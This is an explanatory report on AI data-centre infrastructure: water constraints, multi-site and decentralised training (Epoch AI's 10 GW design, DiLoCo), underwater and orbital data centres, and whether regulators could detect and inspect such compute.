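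Elsewhere, concerns about water have changed the design of data centres. West Des Moines, Iowa, announced in 2022 that it would consider new data centres only if they greatly reduced their peak water use. In Horndal, Sweden, residents objected to Google's using water from a nearby lake. PPC Land reported that the company broke ground there in June 2026 on an air-cooled data centre. Many operators in northern Virginia also use dry coolers, partly because the local utility might not have been able to supply them all with enough water for evaporative cooling.

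Rich companies can also pay for more water. Han and colleagues report that a developer in Louisiana pledged up to $400 million for local waterworks so that it could use evaporative cooling. Google gave The Dalles about $28.5 million worth of water infrastructure under a 2021 agreement covering two new data centre buildings. The infrastructure includes an underground storage system. Together with water rights that Google donated, the system will give the city another 100 million gallons a year, according to Columbia Gorge News.

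The Dalles now wants 150 acres of national forest to triple the size of its reservoir. Environmental groups fear this would take too much water from a river that threatened fish depend on. The mayor, Richard Mays, told OPB, Oregon's public broadcaster, that Google was "really not a factor in this at all" and that the city would have expanded anyway. Ehrlich (2026), in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate*, found evidence for both sides. The city has had plans for a bigger reservoir since 1991, before Google arrived. But in 2020 its staff told federal officials that the existing reservoir would be enough for at least ten years, and a year later they presented Google-funded studies that called for more water infrastructure. The city's population grew by 12% between 2012 and 2024, while Google's water use more than quadrupled. Google's growth probably affected the timing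 of the expansion, even if it wasn't the original reason for it.

Han and colleagues cite a forecast that within five years water will matter more than access to power in deciding where data centres go. That seems unlikely for the largest AI campuses, because developers can already build them without evaporative cooling, as Crusoe did at Abilene. A lack of water makes such a site more expensive and leaves less of its power supply for computing, but it doesn't limit the site's size.

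Splitting a campus among several towns would spread its peak demand over several water systems, but none of these developers is known to have done so for that reason. Each site would need its own power supply, which is usually harder to get than dry coolers.

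## One training run across many sites

Some companies already train a single model at several sites at once, mainly because they can't get enough electricity at one. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (Epoch AI, 2025) describes how to do this on a scale nobody has tried. Its design is a 10 GW training run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800-kilometre ring of optical fibre. After cooling and other overheads, the sites would have about 7.4 GW for computing. That is roughly seven times as much as Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, the largest now operating.

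Each site would be near a gas power station with 300 to 780 MW of spare capacity. The station with the most spare capacity, in Maryland, runs only when local demand peaks and generates about 2% of its maximum annual output. Epoch AI doubts that these stations could supply that much power, but it expects companies could find as much nearby.

### Sharing a batch of data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The chips process the training text in batches. After each batch, they calculate a gradient, which lists how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the model's errors. The software then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the errors, and the next batch begins.

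Epoch AI's design uses data parallelism. Every site holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of each batch, in proportion to its number of chips. The sites then combine their gradients:

g = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₂₃g₂₃

Here g₁ is the first site's gradient and w₁ is its share of the batch. All the sites apply the same combined gradient, so their copies of the model stay identical, and the result is the same as if one data centre had processed the whole batch.

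The sites need to exchange data only once per batch. Splitting each layer of a model among chips requires far more frequent exchanges, which is why Nvidia keeps the links inside its racks short. In Epoch AI's analysis, that kind of splitting happens only within each site.

### Five seconds per batch

The design assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Training it would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 100 times as much as for Grok 4, which was the largest training run at the time. The sites' 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs could finish in 100 days at 30% of their top speed.

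| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of batches | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
| Time per batch | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million | 4.8 seconds |
| Travel time around the ring | 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km | 24 milliseconds |
| Time to send the gradient | 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 192 milliseconds |
| Total exchange | 24 + 192 | 216 milliseconds |

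Epoch AI allowed 250 milliseconds for each exchange, about 5% of the time per batch. If the chips sat idle throughout every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The delay could be shorter, because a site can start sending the gradient for some layers while still calculating the rest.

In the exchange, each site adds its own numbers to a running total and passes the total to its neighbour. The software cuts the gradient into pieces and starts each piece at a different site, so all the links are in use at once. Each link carries about one gradient in each direction. A link running at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable.

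The least certain number in the calculation is probably the batch size. Bigger batches mean fewer exchanges, but beyond a certain size, extra text barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments and estimated that size at 1.1 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer published the details, used batches of at most 63 million tokens. Batches that small would take only 0.27 seconds each, so a 216-millisecond exchange after each one would make the run nearly 80% longer. More fibre could shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time would remain and would lengthen the run by 9% on their own.

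### A $410 million network

Burying a cable costs about $53,000 a kilometre, and the 120 pairs of fibres inside it would add $6,700 a kilometre, so 4,800 kilometres would cost about $290 million. Switches at the 23 sites would cost another $120 million, bringing the total for the network to about $410 million.

The network would cost less than 1% of the $90 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the buildings, and the racks would add about $150 billion. Supplying electricity also costs more than the network. Anthropic is reportedly spending $3.4 billion on gas generators that can produce 1.7 GW (Lorica 2026, *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*). That is eight times the cost of the network, for about a sixth of the power the sites in Epoch AI's estimate would use.

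### Power or heat?

Epoch AI gives six reasons to spread a run over many sites, and none of them is cooling:

- Existing power stations have spare capacity, but it is scattered.
- Utilities hesitate to build for one huge customer that might go bankrupt.
- In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 MW take over 55 months to process.
- A very large load can destabilise the grid.
- Even the highest-capacity American transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.
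- A company can keep expanding a network by adding sites.

John Ketchum, who runs the utility NextEra, said some places could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work".

A single site could probably get rid of the heat. The Palo Verde nuclear plant already sheds about 8 GW of heat. For a 10 GW campus as spread out as the one planned for Shackelford County, the earlier formula gives about 5.5 °C of warming on a night with a light wind, which the chillers could handle.

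Cooling affects how much power the run needs. Epoch AI assumes a PUE of 1.35, so about 2.6 GW of the 10 GW goes to cooling and other overheads. At a PUE of 1.1, the same computers would need about 8.1 GW, and the company could use four fewer sites of average size.

Some engineers and journalists name cooling as a reason to spread training across sites. Nvidia lists "power, cooling, and space" as limits that training across several data centres can overcome, but gives no example of a site that ran short of cooling. An article by Shilov (2026) is headlined *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Meta, attributes the need to use several regions to energy demand and the grid, and mentions cooling only as one of the factors that determine how far apart the buildings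 are.

### What companies have built so far

Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to link distant ones only when they have no better option. A single campus is simpler to run, has fewer links that can fail, and needs permits from fewer authorities. It could also handle a future training method that needs more communication. Epoch AI thinks companies planning for more than 10 GW will prefer to combine sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each.

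Since then, the largest single sites have passed 1 GW of IT power, as Epoch AI expected. But companies began to link sites well before they ran out of room to build bigger ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and that Google did the same with Gemini 1.5.

Google's sites are often close together. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* describes three around Omaha, Nebraska, and Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles (24 kilometres) apart, and a fourth 50 miles (80 kilometres) away in Lincoln. SemiAnalysis expected the four to form a gigawatt-scale cluster by 2026. Google trained Gemini 1.5 at sites in more than one metropolitan area, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by the electricity research institute EPRI, but Google hasn't said how far apart the sites were. Epoch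 AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four neighbouring buildings.

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. It uses data parallelism between buildings and keeps the methods that need the fastest links within each building. Only 11.3% of the traffic crosses between buildings. Meta now wants to train on millions of GPUs in regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart, and has tested links through spools of up to 500 kilometres of fibre.

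Li and colleagues also found a possible weakness in designs like Epoch AI's. Many new models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The sites still have to exchange gradients for all the parameters, so the traffic grows faster than the computing. With many experts, it can be better to give each building some of the model's layers and pass intermediate results between them. This may apply to Epoch AI's hypothetical model, which uses 4 trillion of its 72 trillion parameters at a time.

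Microsoft has the most ambitious network. It connects the Fairwater campus at Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, to another in Atlanta, roughly 700 miles (1,100 kilometres) away, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles (193,000 kilometres) of fibre for this network. It chose a distant second site for the available land and power. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

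Neither announcement names a model that Microsoft has trained across both campuses. The company says the network can support pretraining, in which a model first learns from huge amounts of text, as well as later training and generating synthetic data. Microsoft may therefore use the sites partly for different stages of the same project, which would require much less communication between them than a shared pretraining run.

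Nvidia has published a clearer test of distance. It trained a model with 340 billion parameters on 3,072 GPUs, first in one data centre and then split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres apart. Training across the two sites ran at over 96% of the single-site speed. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip, about twice as long as it would over straight fibre. If signals in Epoch AI's ring were slower by the same factor, their travel time would be about 50 milliseconds and the whole exchange would take 242 milliseconds, just within the limit. But Epoch AI's run would use 1,200 times as many GPUs as Nvidia's test.

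Smaller customers can now buy computing that spans more than one site. In October 2026, WhiteFibre launched a cluster that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. Lagonsin attributes demand for such clusters to limits on power, land and permits.

### Exchanging data less often

Other methods let sites train for many batches before they exchange anything. The best known is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site starts with the same parameters and trains its own copy separately, often for dozens or hundreds of steps. The sites then average how far their copies have moved:

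Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θ_M)] ÷ M

θ stands for the parameters at the last exchange, θ₁ for the first site's parameters now, and M for the number of sites. The software treats Δ as if it were a gradient, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

Kryś and colleagues give an example in which a batch takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60. The chips work only 6% of the time if the sites exchange after every batch, but 97% of the time if they exchange after every 500. However, the sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training and the model can turn out worse.

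In April 2026 Google DeepMind announced a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, in which no site has to wait for the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Existing connections between data centres can supply that. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods over the same kind of link. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

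Decoupled DiLoCo produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for ordinary training. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable results for models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters.

The method also works well when chips break or machines are available only part of the time. The team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds. With eight separate groups of chips, the system used 88% of its capacity for useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that can drop failed machines and continue. In another experiment, the team quadrupled the number of groups for part of the run, as a company might if it had idle chips elsewhere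 at night, and training took 38% less time.

If Epoch AI's 10 GW run could cut its traffic by the same factor as the eight-site simulation, each link would need about 25 terabits a second, which half of one fibre pair could carry, instead of 120 pairs. But Epoch AI's model would have 6,000 times as many parameters as the one DeepMind trained across four regions. An earlier study found that going from one site to eight with the original DiLoCo had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. DeepMind has since changed how it merges the copies, but nobody has published a test near frontier scale.

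Other experiments from 2026 are smaller still. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* spreads the exchanges out so that chips spend less time waiting, and was tested on models with up to about a billion parameters. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated the fibre. In the main test, training lost little when sites missed 2% of the exchanges, equivalent to an outage of about half an hour a day, whereas telecoms companies design long-distance links to fail for no more than about five minutes a year. Sending each number in 5 bits instead of 16 tripled the number of updates the fibre could carry. The main test used a model with only 22,000 parameters, so it is weak evidence of what a frontier model would tolerate.

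Meta already trains across buildings, but it considers only methods that leave the training calculation unchanged, because others would make it harder for its researchers to find the cause when a model goes wrong. Epoch AI's estimate of $410 million for the fibre suggests that a company able to afford it has little reason to take that risk.

### Pooling small machines over the internet

People often use "decentralised training" to describe both one company training a model across several large data centres and thousands of strangers pooling their computers to train one. Kryś and colleagues suggest keeping the term for the strangers and calling the company's version "distributed training". The company and the strangers use many of the same methods but have very different resources.

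Typical home connections upload about 60 megabits a second. At that speed, ordinary data parallelism would take 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Projects make training over the internet practical by combining DiLoCo, which exchanges updates less often, with smaller messages. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model organised by the start-up Prime Intellect, contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, with each number shortened to 8 bits.

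Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in decentralised training projects has grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, compared with 5 times a year for frontier models. At the end of 2025, though, the largest decentralised project had used only about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised projects would catch up in about five and a half years.

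Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade. It thinks the methods could probably work at frontier scale but doubts that volunteers and small companies can bring together enough chips. The largest active network it found, Templar, performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations a second. About 1,500 H100 chips running at 30% of their top speed could do the same, and a frontier data centre could do 300 times as much.

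Epoch AI estimates that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, based on Folding@home and the Bitcoin network. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that rate, a 100-day training run would reach about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing.

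The Folding@home figure is probably too high, because its operations don't translate directly into AI training, as Kryś and colleagues warn. The Bitcoin figure depends on people having a similar reason to invest. Miners earn money from the network automatically, but contributors to an AI model have to hope that someone will pay for it. Large AI companies have little reason to join, since they can build more efficient data centres of their own.

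### Why later training and inference spread more easily

Inference is the easiest work to divide. Once a site has a copy of the finished model, it can serve users without exchanging anything with other sites. A company can therefore run a popular model in many medium-sized data centres, wherever it finds power.

Reinforcement learning is also easier to divide than pretraining. It usually comes after pretraining and makes models better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the chips' time goes into writing the attempts, and each machine can do that alone.

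Kryś and colleagues say the model may run forwards 1,000 times for each update, but Epoch AI says the ratio of arithmetic between running the model and updating it is the same as in pretraining. Both can be right, because an attempt of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 forward passes, one for each token the model writes, while the update can process all 1,000 tokens together. Writing takes much longer for the same amount of arithmetic because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for every token.

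An attempt with 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, while a 16-bit gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. The machines that write the attempts still need regular copies of the updated model, and each 64-gigabyte copy takes almost nine minutes to send at a gigabit a second. But they can keep working with a version a few updates old.

Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. More than 800 machines contributed, and those writing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model. Later benchmarks cited by Kryś and colleagues suggest INTELLECT-2 was worse than the model it started from, though decentralised training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

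Epoch AI's 10 GW design is a deliberately hard case because it is for pretraining alone. A company that built such a network would probably use much of it for reinforcement learning and generating synthetic data, which can run over slower links.

### Large sites, one owner

Dividing a run among large sites does little to hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design would have about 307 MW of power, 12 times as much as the 25 MW cluster that Sastry and colleagues gave as an example of a detectable one. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments could regulate compute, made a similar argument in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. They said only about a dozen companies own enough data centre capacity for frontier training, so governments could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. They added that the construction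 of large new fibre links is easy to track.

New fibre may become a less reliable sign of joint training if methods like Decoupled DiLoCo work for larger models, because companies could then use cables already in the ground. The sites would still need the same total power and cooling. Satellite images could help monitors estimate the size of each site, but couldn't show that two sites were training the same model. To establish that, a regulator would need the company's records, its network data or inspectors inside the sites.

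A rule applied to each building separately would therefore miss most of a run. This hardly matters for a 10 GW run, since even the smallest site's share would be about 150 times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but it matters more for a run just above a threshold. Kryś and colleagues worry about "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the whole. They recommend that cloud companies check customers' identities and share more information with each other. They also warn that network traffic is harder to interpret when exchanges are infrequent.

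In principle, an owner could divide a run much further, for example by splitting a 10 GW run across 1,000 sites of 10 MW each. Epoch AI says that using so many sites would require different methods and bring little benefit, except perhaps to someone who wanted to conceal them. The owner would also have to find 1,000 places with power and staff, and still buy millions of chips.

Reinforcement learning could change this more than pretraining, though Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that its effects were highly uncertain. If most of the computing behind a model went into generating attempts at problems, its developer could use smaller sites with ordinary connections. A government that looked only for giant campuses would see less of the work.

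### Many small machines, no owner

Satellite images are almost useless for detecting a network of volunteers, because the volunteers' machines give off heat in homes, offices and small server rooms that are cooled anyway, and no single location stands out. Templar's computing power, equivalent to 1,500 H100s, would produce only about 2 MW of heat even if it were all in one building.

A project that recruits strangers over the internet is hard to keep secret, so governments are likely to know it exists, but they would have difficulty stopping it. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which the contributors' machines coordinate directly and carry on when some of them leave. Such a network has no company in charge and no main data centre, so a government would have nobody to order to switch it off. No project had gone that far when they wrote in 2025, although some start-ups were aiming for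 it. Where a company still coordinates the work, regulators can deal with that company.

Export controls could still limit such networks, because contributors need chips, but the controls would work slowly and wouldn't affect chips that are already privately owned. Epoch AI concludes that rules based on finding large data centres can't cover models small enough for volunteers to train. For now those models are far behind the frontier, but a network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak could exceed the EU's compute threshold in about 50 days.

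## Data centres under the sea and in orbit

Data centres on the seabed or in orbit are hard to inspect because few people can get to them. If cooling were much better there, companies might move AI computing out of inspectors' reach. The sea cools computers very well, but Microsoft tried underwater data centres and gave up on them. Getting rid of heat is harder in orbit than on the ground, and the companies going there mainly want constant sunlight and freedom from planning disputes.

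### Microsoft's capsule off Orkney

Microsoft began Project Natick in 2013 and put a single rack of servers in the sea off California for a few months in 2015. In June 2018 it lowered a sealed steel capsule into the water off Orkney, in northern Scotland, and left it there for two years. According to Microsoft, the capsule held 864 servers in 12 racks, drew 240 kW and contained dry nitrogen instead of air. Fans moved the servers' heat to pipes carrying seawater.

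This system needs no chillers, cooling towers or fresh water. Even tropical seawater at 30 °C is 15 °C colder than the coolant that Nvidia's newest racks accept. Removing 100 MW of heat takes about 5 cubic metres of seawater a second if the water warms by 5 °C, or 8,300 cubic metres of air a second if the air warms by 10 °C. In the 2015 trial, cooling took 3% of total power, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026). That was impressive in 2015, but the best sites on land have since caught up. Google's overhead for cooling, power conversion and everything else averaged 9% of IT energy in 2025.

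Microsoft also reported that the submerged servers failed at one-eighth of the rate of those on land. ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* reports six failures among 855 submerged servers and a comparison group of 135 servers on land. A rate eight times as high would mean seven or eight failures on land. With numbers this small, the true ratio could be from about a third to a twentieth, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain. Microsoft's team thought the main reasons were that nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does and that nobody was there to bump into anything.

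Microsoft ended the project in 2024. Teague and colleagues say many observers blame the difficulty of servicing and upgrading sealed hardware. The capsule was also tiny by today's standards. Its 864 servers included no GPUs and together drew slightly more power than one Vera Rubin rack.

An operator can get most of the cooling benefit of an undersea data centre by piping seawater into one on land, where technicians can still reach the equipment. Google has done this at Hamina, on the Finnish coast, since 2011.

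### Hainan and Shanghai

The Beijing company Highlander is the only one that Teague and colleagues found running underwater data centres commercially. *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025) reports that it plans to install 100 capsules in three phases off the southern Chinese island of Hainan. Highlander installed the first commercial capsule in 2023 and a second, for AI computing, in February 2025. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, says each can hold up to 500 servers, whereas the largest data centres on land hold more than 10,000. It also says the effect on marine life, particularly during marine heatwaves, is poorly understood.

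Highlander's other site, off Shanghai, is partly submerged and gets nearly all its electricity from an offshore wind farm. It officially opened in May 2026, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). The first phase was running at 2.3 MW that month, enough for about ten Vera Rubin racks. Highlander spreads this power across 192 racks, at about 12 kW each, which makes the site far less dense than a modern AI cluster.

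Zhang (2026) reports in *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* that the full project is planned to reach 24 MW and cost 1.6 billion yuan, or roughly $9.5 million per megawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for the buildings in its 10 GW design comes to $9 million per megawatt. If the Shanghai budget is realistic, construction costs alone would not rule out building at sea, though Teague and colleagues expect the marine work to add a large premium.

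### Why training needs technicians

Large clusters break down often. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's cluster of 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Because the chips work in step, a single fault can stop the whole run.

Most of these interruptions did not need a technician on site, because Meta's software usually restarted the run from a saved copy. The company said it needed significant manual work only three times. But someone eventually has to repair the broken machines. If a quarter of the interruptions had each permanently disabled one of the cluster's 2,048 servers, the cluster would have lost 5% of its servers in 54 days and about 30% in a year. A technician on land can replace a server within hours, but a broken server in one of today's sealed capsules stays broken until a ship lifts the whole capsule out.

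Filling a capsule with nitrogen might make its chips fail less often, but Teague and colleagues don't expect it to help with the optical links between them. Technicians often fix these links by unplugging a connector and plugging it back in, or by cleaning dust off a fibre. An owner could install many spare links and servers, but this would be expensive. The chips would also go out of date, since a new generation of chips arrives every 12 to 18 months and operators expect to leave a capsule down for three to five years. Subsea Cloud, an American company, says it can retrieve its lighter pods in 4 to 16 hours. Nobody has independently confirmed that it has any pods in operation.

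Teague and colleagues examined whether an underwater site could train a model on 100,000 H100s. Such a site would need about 150 MW, or 65 times as much as the Shanghai site was using in May. They judged that the power supply and cooling were practical and that hands-on network maintenance was the most serious obstacle. Inference suits a sealed capsule better because when one server fails, the others keep running and the capsule serves fewer users.

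### Radiators in a vacuum

SpaceX's *Starmind*, the company's page about its planned AI satellites, promises "superior cooling" because heat "radiates freely into the vacuum of space". A vacuum is actually a very good insulator, which is why vacuum flasks keep coffee hot. With no air or water to carry heat away, a satellite can only shed it as infrared radiation. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate for a flat panel that radiates from both sides:

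P ÷ A = 2 × ε × σ × T⁴

P is the heat shed in watts, A is the panel's area in square metres, and T is its temperature in kelvin. The emissivity, ε, is a measure of how well the surface radiates heat relative to a perfect radiator, which has a value of 1. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

A panel at 60 °C (333 K) with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds about 1.25 kW per square metre. A 1 GW data centre would therefore need about 0.8 square kilometres of radiator, equivalent to 110 football pitches. Because the temperature is raised to the fourth power, a hotter panel can be much smaller:

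| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | 0.75 kW | 1.3 km² |
| 60 °C | 1.25 kW | 0.8 km² |
| 100 °C | 2.0 kW | 0.5 km² |

The chips limit how hot the radiator can run, because the coolant has to be colder than the chips and the radiator can't be hotter than the coolant that feeds it. A radiator fed by the warm coolant from Nvidia's racks would average about 50 °C and need 0.9 square kilometres for each gigawatt. *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of the engineering and costs, adds that the radiator panels have to survive punctures and be light enough to launch.

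Radiators also absorb heat. In low orbit, infrared from the Earth offsets roughly a tenth of the heat a 60 °C panel sheds. Direct sunlight on one side would offset about another fifth, even with a reflective white coating, so operators try to keep the panels edge-on to the Sun.

The solar panels need three times the area of the radiators. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square metre, and good space solar cells turn about 30% of it into electricity, so generating one gigawatt takes about 2.5 square kilometres of panels.

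SpaceX's first design, AI1, is consistent with this arithmetic. It has 110 square metres of radiator, according to BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload*, and SpaceX says its computers will draw 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. If both sides radiate, the panels would have to be at about 48 °C for the average load and 67 °C for the peak, or a few degrees hotter to shed the heat they absorb as well. The peak temperature would be high for Nvidia's current racks, but the design is physically reasonable.

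*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes eliminating separate radiators. A dark, flat panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C, whether or not anything uses its electricity. Engineers could therefore attach chips to the back of the solar panel and let it cool them. Each square metre produces about 400 watts, so a 2,300 W chip would need nearly 6 square metres of panel. The chips would be too far apart for short copper links, which makes this design better suited to inference than training.

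### What is in orbit

Starcloud, an American start-up, put an Nvidia H100 into orbit in November 2025. Its chief executive, Philip Johnston, told O'Callaghan (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley is betting big on data centres in space*, that orbit offers vast amounts of solar energy without boiling off fresh water. In August 2026 the company raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.3 billion. It aims to launch two 8 kW satellites in 2027 and has applied for permission to operate up to 88,000, according to *Starcloud Added a $250 Million Series A Extension* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, reports that the company's immediate problem is finding rockets, because SpaceX is due to retire its Falcon 9 in 2028.

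Google launched the first satellite of its Project Suncatcher on 1 October 2026. The refrigerator-sized satellite carries four of Google's own AI chips (TPUs). According to TechRadar's *Just a moonshot?*, its solar panels generate only about 1 kW, so it runs one chip at a time. In its first demonstration, Google's Gemma 4 model wrote a haiku about being in space. *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the chips have to shut down and cool off after about 15 minutes. A radiator less than a metre square could shed 1 kW continuously at 60 °C, so the pauses come from the design of a small prototype, not from a basic limit.

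SpaceX has by far the largest plan. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, approved its application for up to a million AI satellites. At 120 kW each, a million of them would use 120 GW, more than 100 times as much as Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. SpaceX hopes to start mass production in late 2027, but its licence allows a much slower pace. The first satellite has to be in orbit by November 2033 and the full constellation by November 2040, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026).

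### Does it make economic sense?

Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in January 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI within two or three years. Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data centre energy, said later that year that data centres in space could cost up to 100 times as much as those on the ground.

The feasibility of orbital data centres depends heavily on their weight. SpaceX says AI1 will deliver 70 kW per tonne, or about 14 kilograms per kilowatt. *Orbital Data Centers* estimates tens of kilograms per kilowatt. At SpaceX's figure, 1 GW of satellites would weigh about 14,300 tonnes. SpaceX's rockets put a total of 2,213 tonnes into orbit in 2025, according to its share prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026). At that rate, launching 1 GW would take six and a half years, and launching a million satellites, or 120 GW, would take about 775 years. The plan therefore needs Starship,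 the company's much larger rocket, to fly often and be fully reusable. SpaceX acknowledges this in the prospectus and warns that orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability".

The investment firm ARK estimates that SpaceX's launches now cost it about $1,000 per kilogram. At that price, launching one gigawatt would cost $14 billion if the satellites weigh what SpaceX claims, or $50 billion if they weigh 50 kilograms per kilowatt. On land, Epoch AI's estimate for buildings comes to about $12 billion per gigawatt of computing, and gas generators add a few billion more. Google expects launch prices to fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s, according to TechRepublic's *Google’s ‘Project Suncatcher’ Aims to Power AI Data Centers from Space*. That would cut the launch cost to between $3 billion and $10 billion, and orbital data centres might then compete with those on land if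 the satellites are cheap to build.

Musk's date looks far too early. Travis Beals, who leads Suncatcher, doesn't expect computing in orbit to become cheaper than on the ground within five years. Launch costs don't easily explain Corio's upper figure, which may be more accurate for small experimental satellites than for mass-produced ones.

Better cooling adds little to the case for orbit. At a good liquid-cooled site on land, cooling and other overheads add only 7% or 8% to the computers' power, so satellites would save little even if they cut the power used for cooling by a factor of ten, as SpaceX says its own will. The main attractions of orbit are sunlight almost all day and no need for a grid connection or a town's permission. But operators give up repairs, as they do under the sea, and radiation causes additional errors. Google tested its chips with a proton beam, and they kept working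 after nearly three times the dose it expects over a five-year mission.

### Who may inspect them

Teague and colleagues conclude that building and servicing an underwater data centre would be easier to detect than a capsule that is already running. They think an undeclared facility is less likely on the seabed than on land, but they don't rule it out.

The law of the sea puts most undersea data centres under one country's control. A coastal state has sovereignty over the water and seabed out to 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres). Out to 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres), it has the exclusive right to authorise and regulate installations built for economic purposes. Foreign inspectors would need its consent, as they would on land. But the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which bans nuclear weapons from the seabed beyond the 12-mile zone, lets any member observe other members' activities there as long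 as it doesn't interfere with them. A treaty on AI could include a similar clause.

Satellites are much easier to find. Rocket launches are conspicuous. The US military routinely tracks objects as small as about 10 centimetres in low orbit and publishes most of their paths, and AI1 will be 70 metres across. An observer with a good image of a satellite could also estimate its maximum power from the area of its solar panels, at about 400 watts per square metre.

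The Registration Convention of 1975 also requires the launching state to tell the United Nations each object's orbit and general function. "Launching state" covers a country that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the territory or launch site, so several countries can qualify for one satellite and must agree which of them registers it. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the country that registers a satellite keeps jurisdiction over it, and each government is responsible for what its companies do in space. In Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up*, Gregory Radisic, a space lawyer at Bond University, said that the United States therefore remains responsible for SpaceX's satellites, and argued that decisions with global consequences should not rest on domestic licensing alone.

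None of these declarations has to identify the chips on board or the models they run. Twice a year, SpaceX must tell the FCC how many satellites it has deployed, how many have communicated with Earth and how many it has removed from service. SpaceX says AI1 will accept computers from any supplier, so two satellites that look identical could differ greatly in computing capacity.

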